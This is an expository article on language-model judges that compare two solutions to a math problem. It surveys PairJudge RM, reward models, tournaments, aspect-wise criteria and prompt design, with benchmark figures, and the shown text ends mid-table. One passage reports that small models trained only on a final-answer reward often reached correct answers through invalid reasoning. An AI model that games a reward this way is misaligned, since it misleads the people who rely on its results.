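# Language-model judges that compare two solutions to a math problem

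## What a pairwise math judge does

A pairwise math judge is a language model that receives a math problem and two worked answers, checks both, and reports which is right. The worked answers, or candidate solutions, usually come from a language model too, and nobody yet knows whether they are correct. People use these judges when there is no answer key, or when there is more mathematics than anyone has time to read.

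*PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a geometry problem. Six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, make up a regular hexagon, and the solver must find the hexagon's perimeter. The first candidate solution divides 21 by 3 to get a side of 7 inches, then multiplies by the hexagon's six sides to get 42. The second multiplies 21 by the six triangles to get 126.

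The judge's input is a single text containing instructions, the problem, and the two solutions, labeled A and B. Its output is also text and begins with step checks, each of which examines one step of a solution. In this example, the checks for the first solution confirm the side length of 7 and then the total of 42. The checks for the second accept that the triangle's perimeter is 21 but reject the multiplication by six, on the grounds that it confuses area with perimeter. The verdict follows, labeling the first solution correct and the second incorrect.

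That remark is brief but correct. The hexagon has six times the area of one triangle, but not six times the perimeter, because the triangles share sides inside the hexagon. Only 6 of their 18 sides lie on its edge, so its perimeter is 6 × 7 = 42. The second solution's arithmetic is correct (21 × 6 = 126), and so are its claims about the triangles. Its mistake is to infer that the hexagon's perimeter is the sum of the triangles' perimeters, and a judge that only rechecked the arithmetic would have missed it.

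Because each solution gets its own label, the judge can also find both right or both wrong. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, instead asked the judge to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, while Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, ask it to rate each solution from 1 to 10. A preference alone gives less information than a pair of labels. If one solution answers 126, the other answers 84, and both are wrong, a judge that must name a winner will pick a wrong solution.

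### Where the candidate solutions come from

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far, then picks one and appends it. The choice is usually partly random, so the same model can solve the hexagon problem correctly on one attempt and answer 126 on the next.

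Each token a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps first so that the answer can build on them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested this on GSM8K, their collection of grade-school word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2 percent when it had to give the answer straight away. A judge's checks can likewise change its verdict only if they come first, since checks written afterwards can only justify a verdict already given.

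Random variation is a nuisance for anyone who wants a single answer, but it is useful when a model can make many attempts. In best-of-N, a model generates N candidate solutions and a selector keeps the one it rates best. Cobbe and colleagues mostly worked with N = 100. No selector can find a correct solution if none of the N candidates is correct.

Majority voting, the selection method that takes the least computation, uses no judge. Also called self-consistency, it goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and returns the final answer that most of the candidates give. If three of five candidates give 126 and two give 42, it returns 126. It ignores the rest of each solution, so it doesn't work for proofs, which have no short final answer to match. A judge could in principle pick out the one correct solution among many wrong ones, which is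 the main reason to spend extra computation on it.

### Scores and written checks

For some years the usual selector was a reward model, a model trained to give outputs a numerical score. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether solutions' final answers are correct. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a model to predict the label.

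A process reward model learns from a label on every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the model's probabilities that each step is correct. Liu and colleagues describe taking the mean of the step scores instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.63, but the product is 0.08, which reflects how one false step can ruin a solution.

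Many reward models learn from pairs instead. Each training example holds two outputs for the same problem, one preferred to the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between their scores into a probability that the first beats the second. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the problem, y⁺ is the preferred solution, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for solution y to problem x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. L is the loss on one pair, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs. If the two scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred solution scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it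 scores 2 points lower.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Such a model can rank the candidate solutions to one problem, but the top score doesn't show whether that solution is correct.

Sources define "outcome reward model" differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reserves the term for models that learn from a separate right-or-wrong label on each solution. It calls any model trained with the loss above a Bradley-Terry model, even if every pair consists of one correct and one incorrect solution. Liu and colleagues use "outcome reward model" for models trained with that loss.

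All of these models return numbers without reasons, whereas a generative judge writes out its checks first. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this helps. The problem is to find how much a man saves when he cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes out Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each before a 20 percent discount for the bundle. The candidate solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16, and answers 42 instead of 34. A reward model that gave only a score rated this solution 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generative verifier wrote that the bundle should cost 16 dollars, noted that the solution had 8, and concluded that the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues picked this case to make their point, so it illustrates how a bare score can fail but not how often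 that happens.

A written verdict can be converted into a numerical score. In one method, the model checks the solution and then has to say whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes", averaged over several independent rounds of checking because any single round may contain a mistake.

The number of solutions a judge evaluates at once is a separate design choice. A pointwise judge evaluates one candidate solution at a time, and a pairwise judge compares two. Zhang and colleagues' verifier is generative and pointwise, PairJudge RM is generative and pairwise, and other models take two solutions and return only scores. The judge in *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) compares up to 16 solutions at once.

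The hexagon problem shows why a second solution might help. A pointwise judge that sees only the solution that gives 126 has to notice on its own that multiplying by six is suspect. When a judge sees both solutions, their disagreement directs it to the question of whether the perimeter consists of six sides or six triangles. But a second solution that is wrong and persuasive could equally well mislead the judge.

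### Right answers and valid reasoning

"Correct" can mean two things in this field. Answer correctness is whether the final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning. Reasoning validity is whether every step holds. In the hexagon case, the solution that answers 42 has both, and the other has neither. But suppose a third solution doubled 21 to get 42, on the premise that the hexagon has twice the triangle's area. Its answer would be right but its reasoning invalid, because the hexagon has six times the triangle's area.

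A solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps, but a wrong answer always means that at least one step is invalid, counting the reading of the problem and the statement of the result as steps.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo et al., 2026) presents a dataset of solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. According to the solution, the number must be 20 under a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". That answer is correct, but the solution contains no derivation of it, only the assertion, a check that 20 fits, and a claim that the result is necessary. A judge should pass this solution if it is assessing answer correctness and fail it if it is assessing the validity of the reasoning.

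Anyone who sets up a judge has to decide whether it should assess the final answer or the reasoning, and the common training methods don't clearly separate the two. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by final answer alone and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would count as correct. Lightman and colleagues reported the same flaw in their own automatic grading. PairJudge RM's prompt requires the judge to check every step, but the label it gives at the end is for the answer.

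### What the verdicts are for

Pairwise judges are most often used to choose among sampled solutions. Liu and colleagues run a knockout tournament in which the judge compares candidates in pairs. In the hexagon example, the candidates also include solutions that answer 84 and 21, and the solution that answers 42 wins. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a single-elimination tournament for math solutions in which several verifiers, each checking a different aspect of the solutions, vote on every match.

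Verdicts can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For problems with a known numerical answer, a program can assign the reward by comparing answers, without a judge. But this doesn't check the reasoning, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a generative verifier to supply the reward instead. It reads one proof at a time, lists the faults it finds, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Singh and colleagues use pairwise judging instead, training a single model both to write solutions and to judge pairs of them, so that its judging keeps up as its solutions improve.

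Proofs and open problems have no answer key or final number to compare, so a judge can grade only whether the reasoning is valid. Shao and colleagues had this situation in mind, and were motivated by the observation that people can find faults in a proof without having seen a correct one. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large study of proofs written by language models, provides a pairwise example. To pick the best of several proofs of one statement, it uses OpenAI's o4-mini to compare every pair and judge which proof is better or whether they are equal. It then fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the results and keeps the proof with the highest rating. This task is harder than the hexagon example because the best of several proofs may still be wrong, and there is no key to check it against.

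### History

The practice of using language models as judges developed in chatbot evaluation. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models grade the replies of chat assistants. They distinguished pairwise comparison, the grading of single answers, and grading with a reference answer, which is a known correct answer shown to the judge. They also found that GPT-4 misjudged an elementary math problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. In August 2024 Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers that write out their checks, instead of prompting general-purpose models. PairJudge RM combined written checks with the pairwise format in January 2025. The three models that wrote the solutions used to test PairJudge RM solved between 42 and 74 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, on a single try. Newer models are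 much stronger. All nine that Sun and colleagues tested in 2026 solved at least 94.7 percent of a set drawn mainly from GSM8K and MATH, though that set is partly easier.

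## Comparing two solutions or grading each one alone

A second solution helps a judge most when it differs from the first at one identifiable point. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Hannah Guan and Yilun Du give an example from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20, counting rotations and reflections as different. Both solutions show that 7 can stand only between 1 and 2, and both find eight arrangements with 7 in a fixed place. One gives 8 as its answer, while the other multiplies by the seven places where 7 could stand and gets the correct answer, 56.

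As in the hexagon problem, a judge that sees both solutions can check the point where they disagree. It only has to decide whether rotations count separately, and under the problem's wording they do. A judge that sees only the first solution would have to notice a missing step when every written step is correct.

This benefit depends on the two solutions disagreeing. If both had forgotten the rotations, both would answer 8, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake. Models often repeat a mistake across attempts, so this will happen with some pairs.

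Grades given to single solutions also tend to cluster at the top of the scale, which Singh and colleagues call score saturation. In one of their examples, a model wrote 16 programs for a coding problem and rated each one alone from 1 to 10. Only four programs were correct, but twelve got a 10. Choosing at random among those twelve would find a correct program at most a third of the time. On another problem, the only correct program got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10. Pairwise judging picked a correct program on both problems.

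Singh and colleagues also show a case where single grading did better. The task was to fix a bug in the Django web framework. Single grading chose a short patch that worked, while pairwise judging chose a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. They attribute this to the way a more complex patch can look more thorough next to a simple one.

### Do absolute scores lack a common scale?

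Singh and colleagues support their examples with a theoretical argument. They note that a Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores, and infer that a judge grading solutions one at a time has no common scale to grade on and that "which of these two is better?" is the better-posed question.

The premise is true of quantities inferred from preferences. If we know only that readers prefer one essay to another, the data contain no zero point. The evidence from human graders also concerns judgments of this kind. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, where experts with the same guidelines gave the same paper very different scores.

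But the answer to a math problem is right or wrong whatever anyone prefers. In the math prompt that Singh and colleagues use, 10 means certainly correct, 5 means uncertain and 1 means certainly incorrect, so anyone with the answer key can check the ratings. If a judge gives each of twelve programs a 10 when at least eight are wrong, the problem is the judge's overconfidence rather than the scale.

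Their training method also relies on an absolute scale. When they train a model to judge pairs of programs, they convert its ratings to a range from 0 to 1. The model earns a reward only for ratings within 0.2 of the true value, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. So the pairwise judge learns to give each program an absolute rating, even though it sees two programs at once.

Selection also doesn't need a scale that holds across problems. A judge only has to rank solutions to the same problem, so a 7 can mean different things on easy and hard problems. But ties and random variation between separate gradings of the same problem can make selection less accurate. The size of these effects depends on the judge, so experiments are needed to show whether comparing pairs works better.

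### Accuracy on individual solutions

Liu and colleagues trained two judges on the same problems and solutions. They trained one on pairs of solutions and the other, which they call a critic, on single solutions, so the critic had twice as many training examples. On problems from MATH, the pairwise judge was 70.4 percent accurate and the critic was 67.7 percent accurate. On Olympiad Bench, a harder set of competition problems, their accuracies were 64.2 and 56.9 percent.

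However, every pair in the test consisted of two solutions with different final answers, so at most one could be correct. If both seemed convincing, the pairwise judge could infer that it had missed an error, a clue the critic didn't have. The knockout tournament also matches solutions with different answers, so the pairwise judge has this advantage in actual use too. But the test doesn't show that seeing a second solution makes a judge better at checking the steps of the first.

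Because of how the pairs were built, at least half of the test solutions were wrong. A judge that rejected every solution would therefore have scored at least 50 percent, so the critic's 56.9 percent on Olympiad Bench is a weak baseline.

The critic's scores were also unstable. Each score is the probability the critic assigned to the word "correct" in its written reasoning. For the hexagon problem, Liu and colleagues show two correct solutions that both divide 21 by 3 and multiply by 6, in nearly the same words. The critic gave one 0.0006 and the other 0.9999. The pairwise judge passed both.

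A likely cause is that once the model has written in its check that a step is wrong, it gives the word "correct" a very low probability. One mistake in the check can therefore move the score from one end of the scale to the other. But this is a single example, chosen to show the problem.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap for GPT-4o. The model's agreement with human judgments was 0.88 when it compared two steps and 0.32 when it scored solutions, and its consistency was 0.84 and 0.72. But it compared single steps and scored whole solutions, so the amount of text to check changed along with the format. Random choices between two options would also match a person's choices about half the time, while random scores with several possible values would match less often. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of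 the gap comes from comparing.

### Picking one solution from many

A judge used to select solutions should also be compared with majority voting. Liu and colleagues drew 16, 32 or 64 solutions per problem from each of three models and compared their PairJudge RM tournament with eight reward models and with voting. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and sample size, PairJudge RM scored 73.0 percent on MATH-500, voting 69.4 and the best reward model 66.3. On Olympiad Bench the averages were 33.9, 32.8 and 30.0, in the same order, and voting won in two of the nine combinations.

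The margin over voting was 3.6 points on one set, about half the margin over the best reward model, and 1.1 points on the other, about a quarter of it. Like voting, the tournament may also benefit from agreement among candidates, because an answer that many of them share has more entrants.

One of the eight reward models takes two solutions as input but returns only scores, with no written checks. It averaged 62.4 percent on MATH-500, the lowest of all. Showing a model two solutions is evidently not enough for good results, and the written checks may account for much of PairJudge RM's advantage. But the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

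Liu and colleagues' main claim is a relative improvement of 40 to 60 percent on difficult problems, so a rise from 20 to 30 percent correct would count as 50 percent. The difficult problems are the half of MATH-500 with the most wrong solutions out of 64 candidates per problem. The comparison is with two reward models, EurusRM-7B and RLHFlow-8B-DS-Data, and leaves out voting, which did better overall than either of them.

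Singh and colleagues kept more of the set-up the same for both methods. In their main tests, the same model writes and judges the solutions, and the two prompts differ mainly in whether they ask for one rating or two. For mathematics, both prompts instruct the judge to grade only the final answer. With 16 solutions per problem, pairwise judging beat single grading on HMMT by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

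These gains amount to very few problems. Singh and colleagues don't state how many HMMT problems they used, but the individual rounds of the February 2025 contest have 30, and the gains would be three and two problems out of 30. If two equally good methods differ on three problems, the same method will be right on all three one time in four. The pairwise method could also use up to 48 comparisons for 16 solutions, whereas single grading used 16 ratings.

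Their evidence from programming is stronger. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, pairwise judging raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1 to 73.3 percent, a gain of 12 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 33.3 percent with pairwise judging and 28.3 percent with single grading.

The paper also compares the two methods on coding problems, with 64 model calls for each. Single grading used 32 calls to generate solutions and 32 to rate them, while pairwise judging used 16 to generate solutions and 48 to compare them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33 percent with single grading and 45 percent with pairwise judging. Extra computation can't explain that gap, but there is no matching test for the paper's math problems.

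*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared both formats against voting on math problems. Two general-purpose models judged eight solutions per problem from each of two solvers. The table shows average accuracy in percent across seven benchmarks.

| Solver | Judge | One at a time | In pairs | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
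| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.3 | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.5 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview | 68.9 | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 69.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

Judging in pairs beat single grading in three of the four cases and lost in the other. Single grading lost to voting in all four. Judging in pairs beat voting in three cases, but by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. The largest gains came with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On GaoKao 2023 En, a set of problems from China's college entrance exam, judging in pairs raised its accuracy from 70.1 to 75.8 percent for the smaller solver and from 75.3 to 79.5 percent for the larger one. On Olympiad Bench, accuracy rose from 46.2 to 50.4 percent for the smaller solver and from 51.0 to 55.1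 percent for the larger one.

Some of the difference may come from the rule for single grading, which kept the solution with the highest share of steps marked correct. Under this rule, a ten-step solution with one fatal error scores 0.9 and beats a correct five-step solution that scores 0.8 because the judge wrongly rejected one step. A different rule, such as rejecting any solution with a step marked incorrect, might have worked better for single grading.

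The 72-billion-parameter process reward model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained returns only scores, but it did better than either format here. It reached 69.3 percent with the smaller solver and 70.7 percent with the larger. The weak results of reward models against PairJudge RM therefore don't generalize to all reward models.

### Pairs and named criteria

Pairwise judging can use a general question, such as which solution is better, or specific ones about calculation errors or edge cases. Guan and Du varied the type of question separately from the number of solutions the judge sees. Their method, Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments (APT), needs no training. It samples eight solutions to a problem and runs a knockout tournament with five votes per match, each from a prompt with its own criterion.

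For mathematics, the five prompts ask which solution

- handles units better;
- is more comprehensive and better explained;
- has fewer mistakes and calculation errors;
- applies domain knowledge better;
- deals better with edge cases.

The judge may return no preference for any prompt. Each prompt runs twice, once with the solutions in each order, to counter position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5-mini judged those from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B.

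The main alternative applies the same criteria to one solution at a time. The judge approves or rejects each solution under each of the five prompts, and the solution with the most approvals wins. Another variant compares pairs without the criteria, asking the judge a generic "which solution is better?" five times per match. The math problems were 150 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 93 from HMMT. The table gives accuracy in percent. Guan and Du report no results for the generic question with Qwen3-8B.

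| Method | GPT-5.2, AIME | GPT-5.2, HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.00 | 26.88 | 96.67 | 50.54 | 21.33 | 7.53 |
| Reward model | 68.00 | 30.11 | 97.33 | 50.54 | 24.00 | 6.45 |
| Pairs, five generic queries | 69.33 | 31.18 | 95.33 | 49.46 | – | – |
| Single solutions, named criteria | 78.00 | 36.56 | 96.67 | 50.54 | 28.67 | 7.53 |
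| Pairs, named criteria (APT) | 82.67 | 39.78 | 98.00 | 54.84 | 31.33 | 10.75 |

APT came first in every column, but some of its leads are small. Guan and Du estimated the uncertainty for two of the three generators by resampling the problems 10,000 times. The next table shows APT's gains in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Generator and problems | Gain over single solutions with named criteria | Gain over majority voting |
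|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 4.67 (1.33 to 10.67) | 16.67 (10.67 to 22.67) |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 3.23 (−1.08 to 8.60) | 12.90 (4.30 to 21.51) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 1.33 (−0.67 to 4.00) | 1.33 (−0.67 to 3.33) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 4.30 (0.00 to 9.68) | 4.30 (1.08 to 8.61) |

The middle column shows the effect of pairing alone, since both methods use the same criteria and judge models. The gains are seven, three, two and four problems, and only the first interval lies wholly above zero. The evidence was stronger outside mathematics. Guan and Du also tested two chess tasks and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which spans many academic fields. The interval excluded zero in all six of those comparisons with single judging.

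APT gained more from its named criteria than from comparing solutions in pairs. With GPT-5.2 on AIME, removing the criteria lowered APT's accuracy by 13.33 points, or 20 problems, while removing the pairs lowered it by 4.67. Generic pairwise judging did worse than single judging with named criteria for both generators and on both problem sets, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell slightly below voting. It also used 70 calls per problem (seven matches, five queries, two orders), compared with 40 for single judging (eight solutions, five prompts). Guan and Du give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, but a gap of 20 problems out of 150 is hard to attribute to chance.

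The reason the criteria help so much is less clear. Guan and Du favor the explanation that five answers to the same generic question tend to share errors, while answers to five different questions can be wrong in different places. The wording of the criteria supports this, since only one of the five is directly about mistakes and the one about explanation has little to do with correctness. Variety may therefore matter more than the particular choice of criteria. Guan and Du also didn't test single solutions with a generic question, so we can't tell whether criteria help pairwise judging more than they help single grading.

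APT does slightly better than single judging, but it makes more calls, and each call includes two solutions instead of one. Guan and Du say it uses up to about four times as many input tokens. They don't report how well single judging would have done with the same token budget.

Guan and Du list exact model versions but not the generators' reasoning settings, which determine how much each model could work through before answering. GPT-5.2 reached only 66 percent on AIME by voting, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a judge in the main experiment, reached 88 percent on the same problems when it wrote the solutions itself. This suggests that GPT-5.2 probably ran with little or no reasoning. A selector has more to gain when the generator makes avoidable mistakes, so the gain of 16.67 points over voting may not carry over to GPT-5.2 at full reasoning effort.

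Pairing helped more in another experiment, where one small model both wrote and judged the solutions. With GPT-5-mini, APT scored 64.67 percent on AIME against 57.33 for single judging, and 35.48 against 29.03 on HMMT. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, APT scored 90.00 against 84.67 on AIME and 38.71 against 32.26 on HMMT, and single judging did worse than plain voting on both sets. Guan and Du give no intervals for this experiment, but its results agree with those of Singh and colleagues, who also had models judge their own work. Singh and colleagues note earlier findings that models accept wrong solutions too readily when they grade their own one at a time.

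Even a perfect judge would have scored only slightly higher in some of these tests. When Guan and Du raised the number of solutions per problem to 16, GPT-5.2 produced no correct solution for 57.0 percent of the HMMT problems. APT passed over a correct solution on only one problem (1.1 percent).

### When to use each form

Pairwise judging suits the task of picking one solution from several that disagree, especially when a model judges its own work. If the final answers are short enough to match, majority voting should come first, as a baseline for any judge to beat. Based on the APT results, it also makes sense to replace a generic question with several specific ones before switching to pairs. On a small budget, grading single solutions against named criteria may work better than comparing pairs with a vague prompt.

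Single grading is the natural choice when there is only one solution, as when a teacher marks a student's work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that grade one student's solution using a rubric and a reference answer. It points out that rubric grading and feedback to students need calibrated absolute judgments. Deciding whether to accept a proof also needs such judgments, since the better of two proofs may still be wrong.

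Grading each solution alone takes less computation in training, where a model produces many solutions to each problem and every one needs a reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a 2026 experiment outside mathematics that rewards each output by its average win rate against all the others in its group. A group of eight outputs requires 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while grading them separately requires only eight grades. The paper reports that comparing outputs took much more computation, especially with judges that reason before their verdict.

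A judge can also be trained on pairs and then used to grade solutions one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small judge that checks the individual steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through a series of actions. The judge was trained on single items and on a pair made from each one, but was used only on single steps. Adding the pairs raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 2.5 points over training on single items alone. Nobody has yet shown the same gain for math solutions.

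## How to write the prompt

The most detailed published prompt for a pairwise math judge is the template that Liu and colleagues wrote for PairJudge RM. It takes up about a page, and its parts come in this order:

1. The task: check two responses to a math question step by step, then judge whether each is correct.
2. Answer extraction: find both final answers and, if they differ, make sure not to pass both.
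3. Step checks: examine every step for accurate calculation, sound logic and completeness, and set out the evidence on a step before concluding anything about it.
4. The verdict: label each response's answer correct or incorrect, inside fixed tags. A note adds that both may be right and both may be wrong.
5. Tips: rederive the key steps, redo the calculations, and compare the responses where they take similar steps.
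6. The output format a second time, followed by the question and the two responses, each between its own tags.

Anyone who writes such a prompt faces the same decisions, and other groups have made several of them differently.

### Which standard the judge applies

The PairJudge template has no instruction for a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. Singh and colleagues cover this case in their math prompt. They instruct the judge to grade only the final answer, to use the reasoning only to decide whether that answer can be trusted, and to give no credit for rigor or quality of method. In their prompt for programs, they instead instruct the judge to prefer the more robust program if both look correct.

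In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the judge two solutions that both reach the right answer, tell it so, and ask which has the better reasoning. They use a second prompt to check one solution at a time for any error in the reasoning, whether or not the final answer is right. Typos, matters of style and unusual but valid methods don't count as errors.

The two standards can produce opposite verdicts on the same pair. Suppose solution A to the hexagon problem correctly finds six 7-inch sides but writes 6 × 7 = 48 in the last line. Solution B reaches the correct answer, 42, by doubling 21, which is invalid reasoning. A judge that grades final answers must choose B. A judge that compares the reasoning would probably choose A, because its method is sound and it makes only one arithmetic error. A judge that labels each solution valid or invalid should fail both.

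Such conflicts are common with small models. Zimmer and colleagues trained three of them with a reward for the final answer alone. One model wrongly computed 4.7619 percent, then rounded it to 5, the expected answer. In an audit, 16, 21 and 31 percent of the three models' correct answers had reasoning that did not pass. These models had only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and a language model did the audit, so the rates for stronger solvers may be quite different.

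Some prompts use both standards and rank them. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a prompt for comparing competition solutions puts correctness first and uses clarity or elegance only to choose between solutions that are equally correct and rigorous. A prompt in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reverses the order. It tells the judge to choose the response that is logically sound and free of errors or, if both contain errors, the one that arrives at the correct answer. Under this second rule, the judge should choose B in the hexagon pair above.

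### What the judge sees

The judge needs the problem and both solutions. Current reasoning models first work through a problem at length and then write a shorter solution for the reader, and either text could be called the solution. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Arena* that the full reasoning behind two solutions can exceed 160,000 tokens. Their judge could read 32,768 tokens at once, so they gave it only the written solutions. A judge that sees only the written solutions can assess the argument in them but not how the solver arrived at it.

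Zhou and colleagues also give the judge a reference answer. In a short prompt, they ask which of two attempts is better, state the correct answer, and tell the judge to compare final answers and quality of reasoning. They use this prompt in training when a program has checked a group of solutions against the reference and found all of them right or all of them wrong, because the program's results then can't show which solutions are better.

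The paper includes two of the resulting verdicts. In the first, both solutions correctly find that nine functions of the form f(x) = ln(x² + 1) have the range {0, 1, 2}. The judge preferred the solution that stated that the domain may contain only points where f(x) is 0, 1 or 2. The difference is small, because the other solution also counted only those points.

In the second example, the problem is to count the possible final scores in a ten-question quiz, and the reference answer is 27. One solution is a guess of 41. The other gets 20 by counting two possible scores for one question and four for two questions, then assuming 2n for n questions. The judge preferred the solution with the answer 20 because it showed some reasoning and its answer was closer to 27.

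The judge's first reason is fair, because the pattern holds for up to three questions and breaks only at four, where nine scores are possible. The second is weak, because a wrong count isn't more nearly correct for being closer to the right number. The judge could give this reason only because it had the reference, and the prompt's instruction to compare final answers encourages such reasoning when both answers are wrong.

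A reference answer makes it much easier to judge whether a solution's answer is correct, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. One prompt in *SLMJury* (2026) has the judge compare a student's answer with the known one and ignore the steps. A program can often do this with less computation, though a model is better at recognizing the same answer in a different form. The reference helps less with judging whether the reasoning is valid, because a mismatch doesn't show which step is wrong and invalid steps can still lead to a matching answer.

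When a judge picks among solutions to a new problem, which is the main use of best-of-N, there is no reference answer. The judge can write one itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reproduces a prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, in which the judge first writes its own answer and then compares both responses with it. Zheng and colleagues found that the answers shown to GPT-4 misled it, which is a reason to have the judge write its answer in a separate call, before it sees either solution.

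The judge's own answer may be wrong. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, start from the observation that a model may fail to solve a hard problem and still tell reliably which of two solutions is better. A model that treats its own wrong answer as the answer key doesn't use that ability. The prompt should therefore present the judge's answer as a third attempt that may also be mistaken.

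### Extracting the final answers

The PairJudge template tells the judge to find both final answers before it checks anything. If the answers differ, the judge must not mark both responses correct, since at most one can be right. Only this rule makes real use of having two solutions. For example, if one solution answers 42 and the other 126, and the judge finds no fault in either, it has to check them again.

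The rule fails when two answers look different but are both acceptable:

- Equivalent forms: 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, and 42 inches is the same length as 3.5 feet.
- Several valid answers: if the problem asks for a prime above 100, both 101 and 103 are right. If it asks for an antiderivative of sin 2x, sin² x and −cos² x are both right, because they differ by a constant.
- Ambiguous questions: the seven-number circle problem has the answer 56 because it counts rotations as different. Without that sentence, 8 would be a reasonable answer too.
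- Several parts: one solution may end with the answer to part (a) and the other with the answer to part (b).

In these cases the rule makes the judge reject a correct solution. Liu and colleagues rarely had this trouble because they filtered their training problems. They removed proofs, multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and problems that had several sub-questions, an answer in words, or an equals sign in the answer. Anyone who uses the template on unfiltered problems should add an exception that has the judge check, before applying the rule, whether the two answers are forms of the same value and whether the problem allows more than one correct answer.

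The template lacks the converse rule, that two solutions giving the same answer to the same question are either both right or both wrong under the answer standard. A judge that passes one and fails the other has contradicted itself or switched to judging the reasoning. Liu and colleagues didn't need this rule for their tournament, which only matches solutions with different answers, but other uses do.

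Sometimes a solution has no final answer to extract, for instance because the solver ran out of tokens. Neither the PairJudge template nor Singh and colleagues' math prompt covers this case. Under the answer standard such a solution should fail, however good its first steps are, and it's better to state this in the prompt than to let the judge guess how the solution would have ended. It also helps to have solvers mark their answers, as Singh and colleagues do by telling theirs to put the final answer in a LaTeX box.

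### The form of the verdict

Published prompts use four main forms of verdict. The table shows what an error-free judge would output in each form if it judged only final answers.

| Truth about A and B | Forced choice | Choice with a tie | Two labels | Two ratings, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | A or B | Tie | Correct, correct | 10, 10 |
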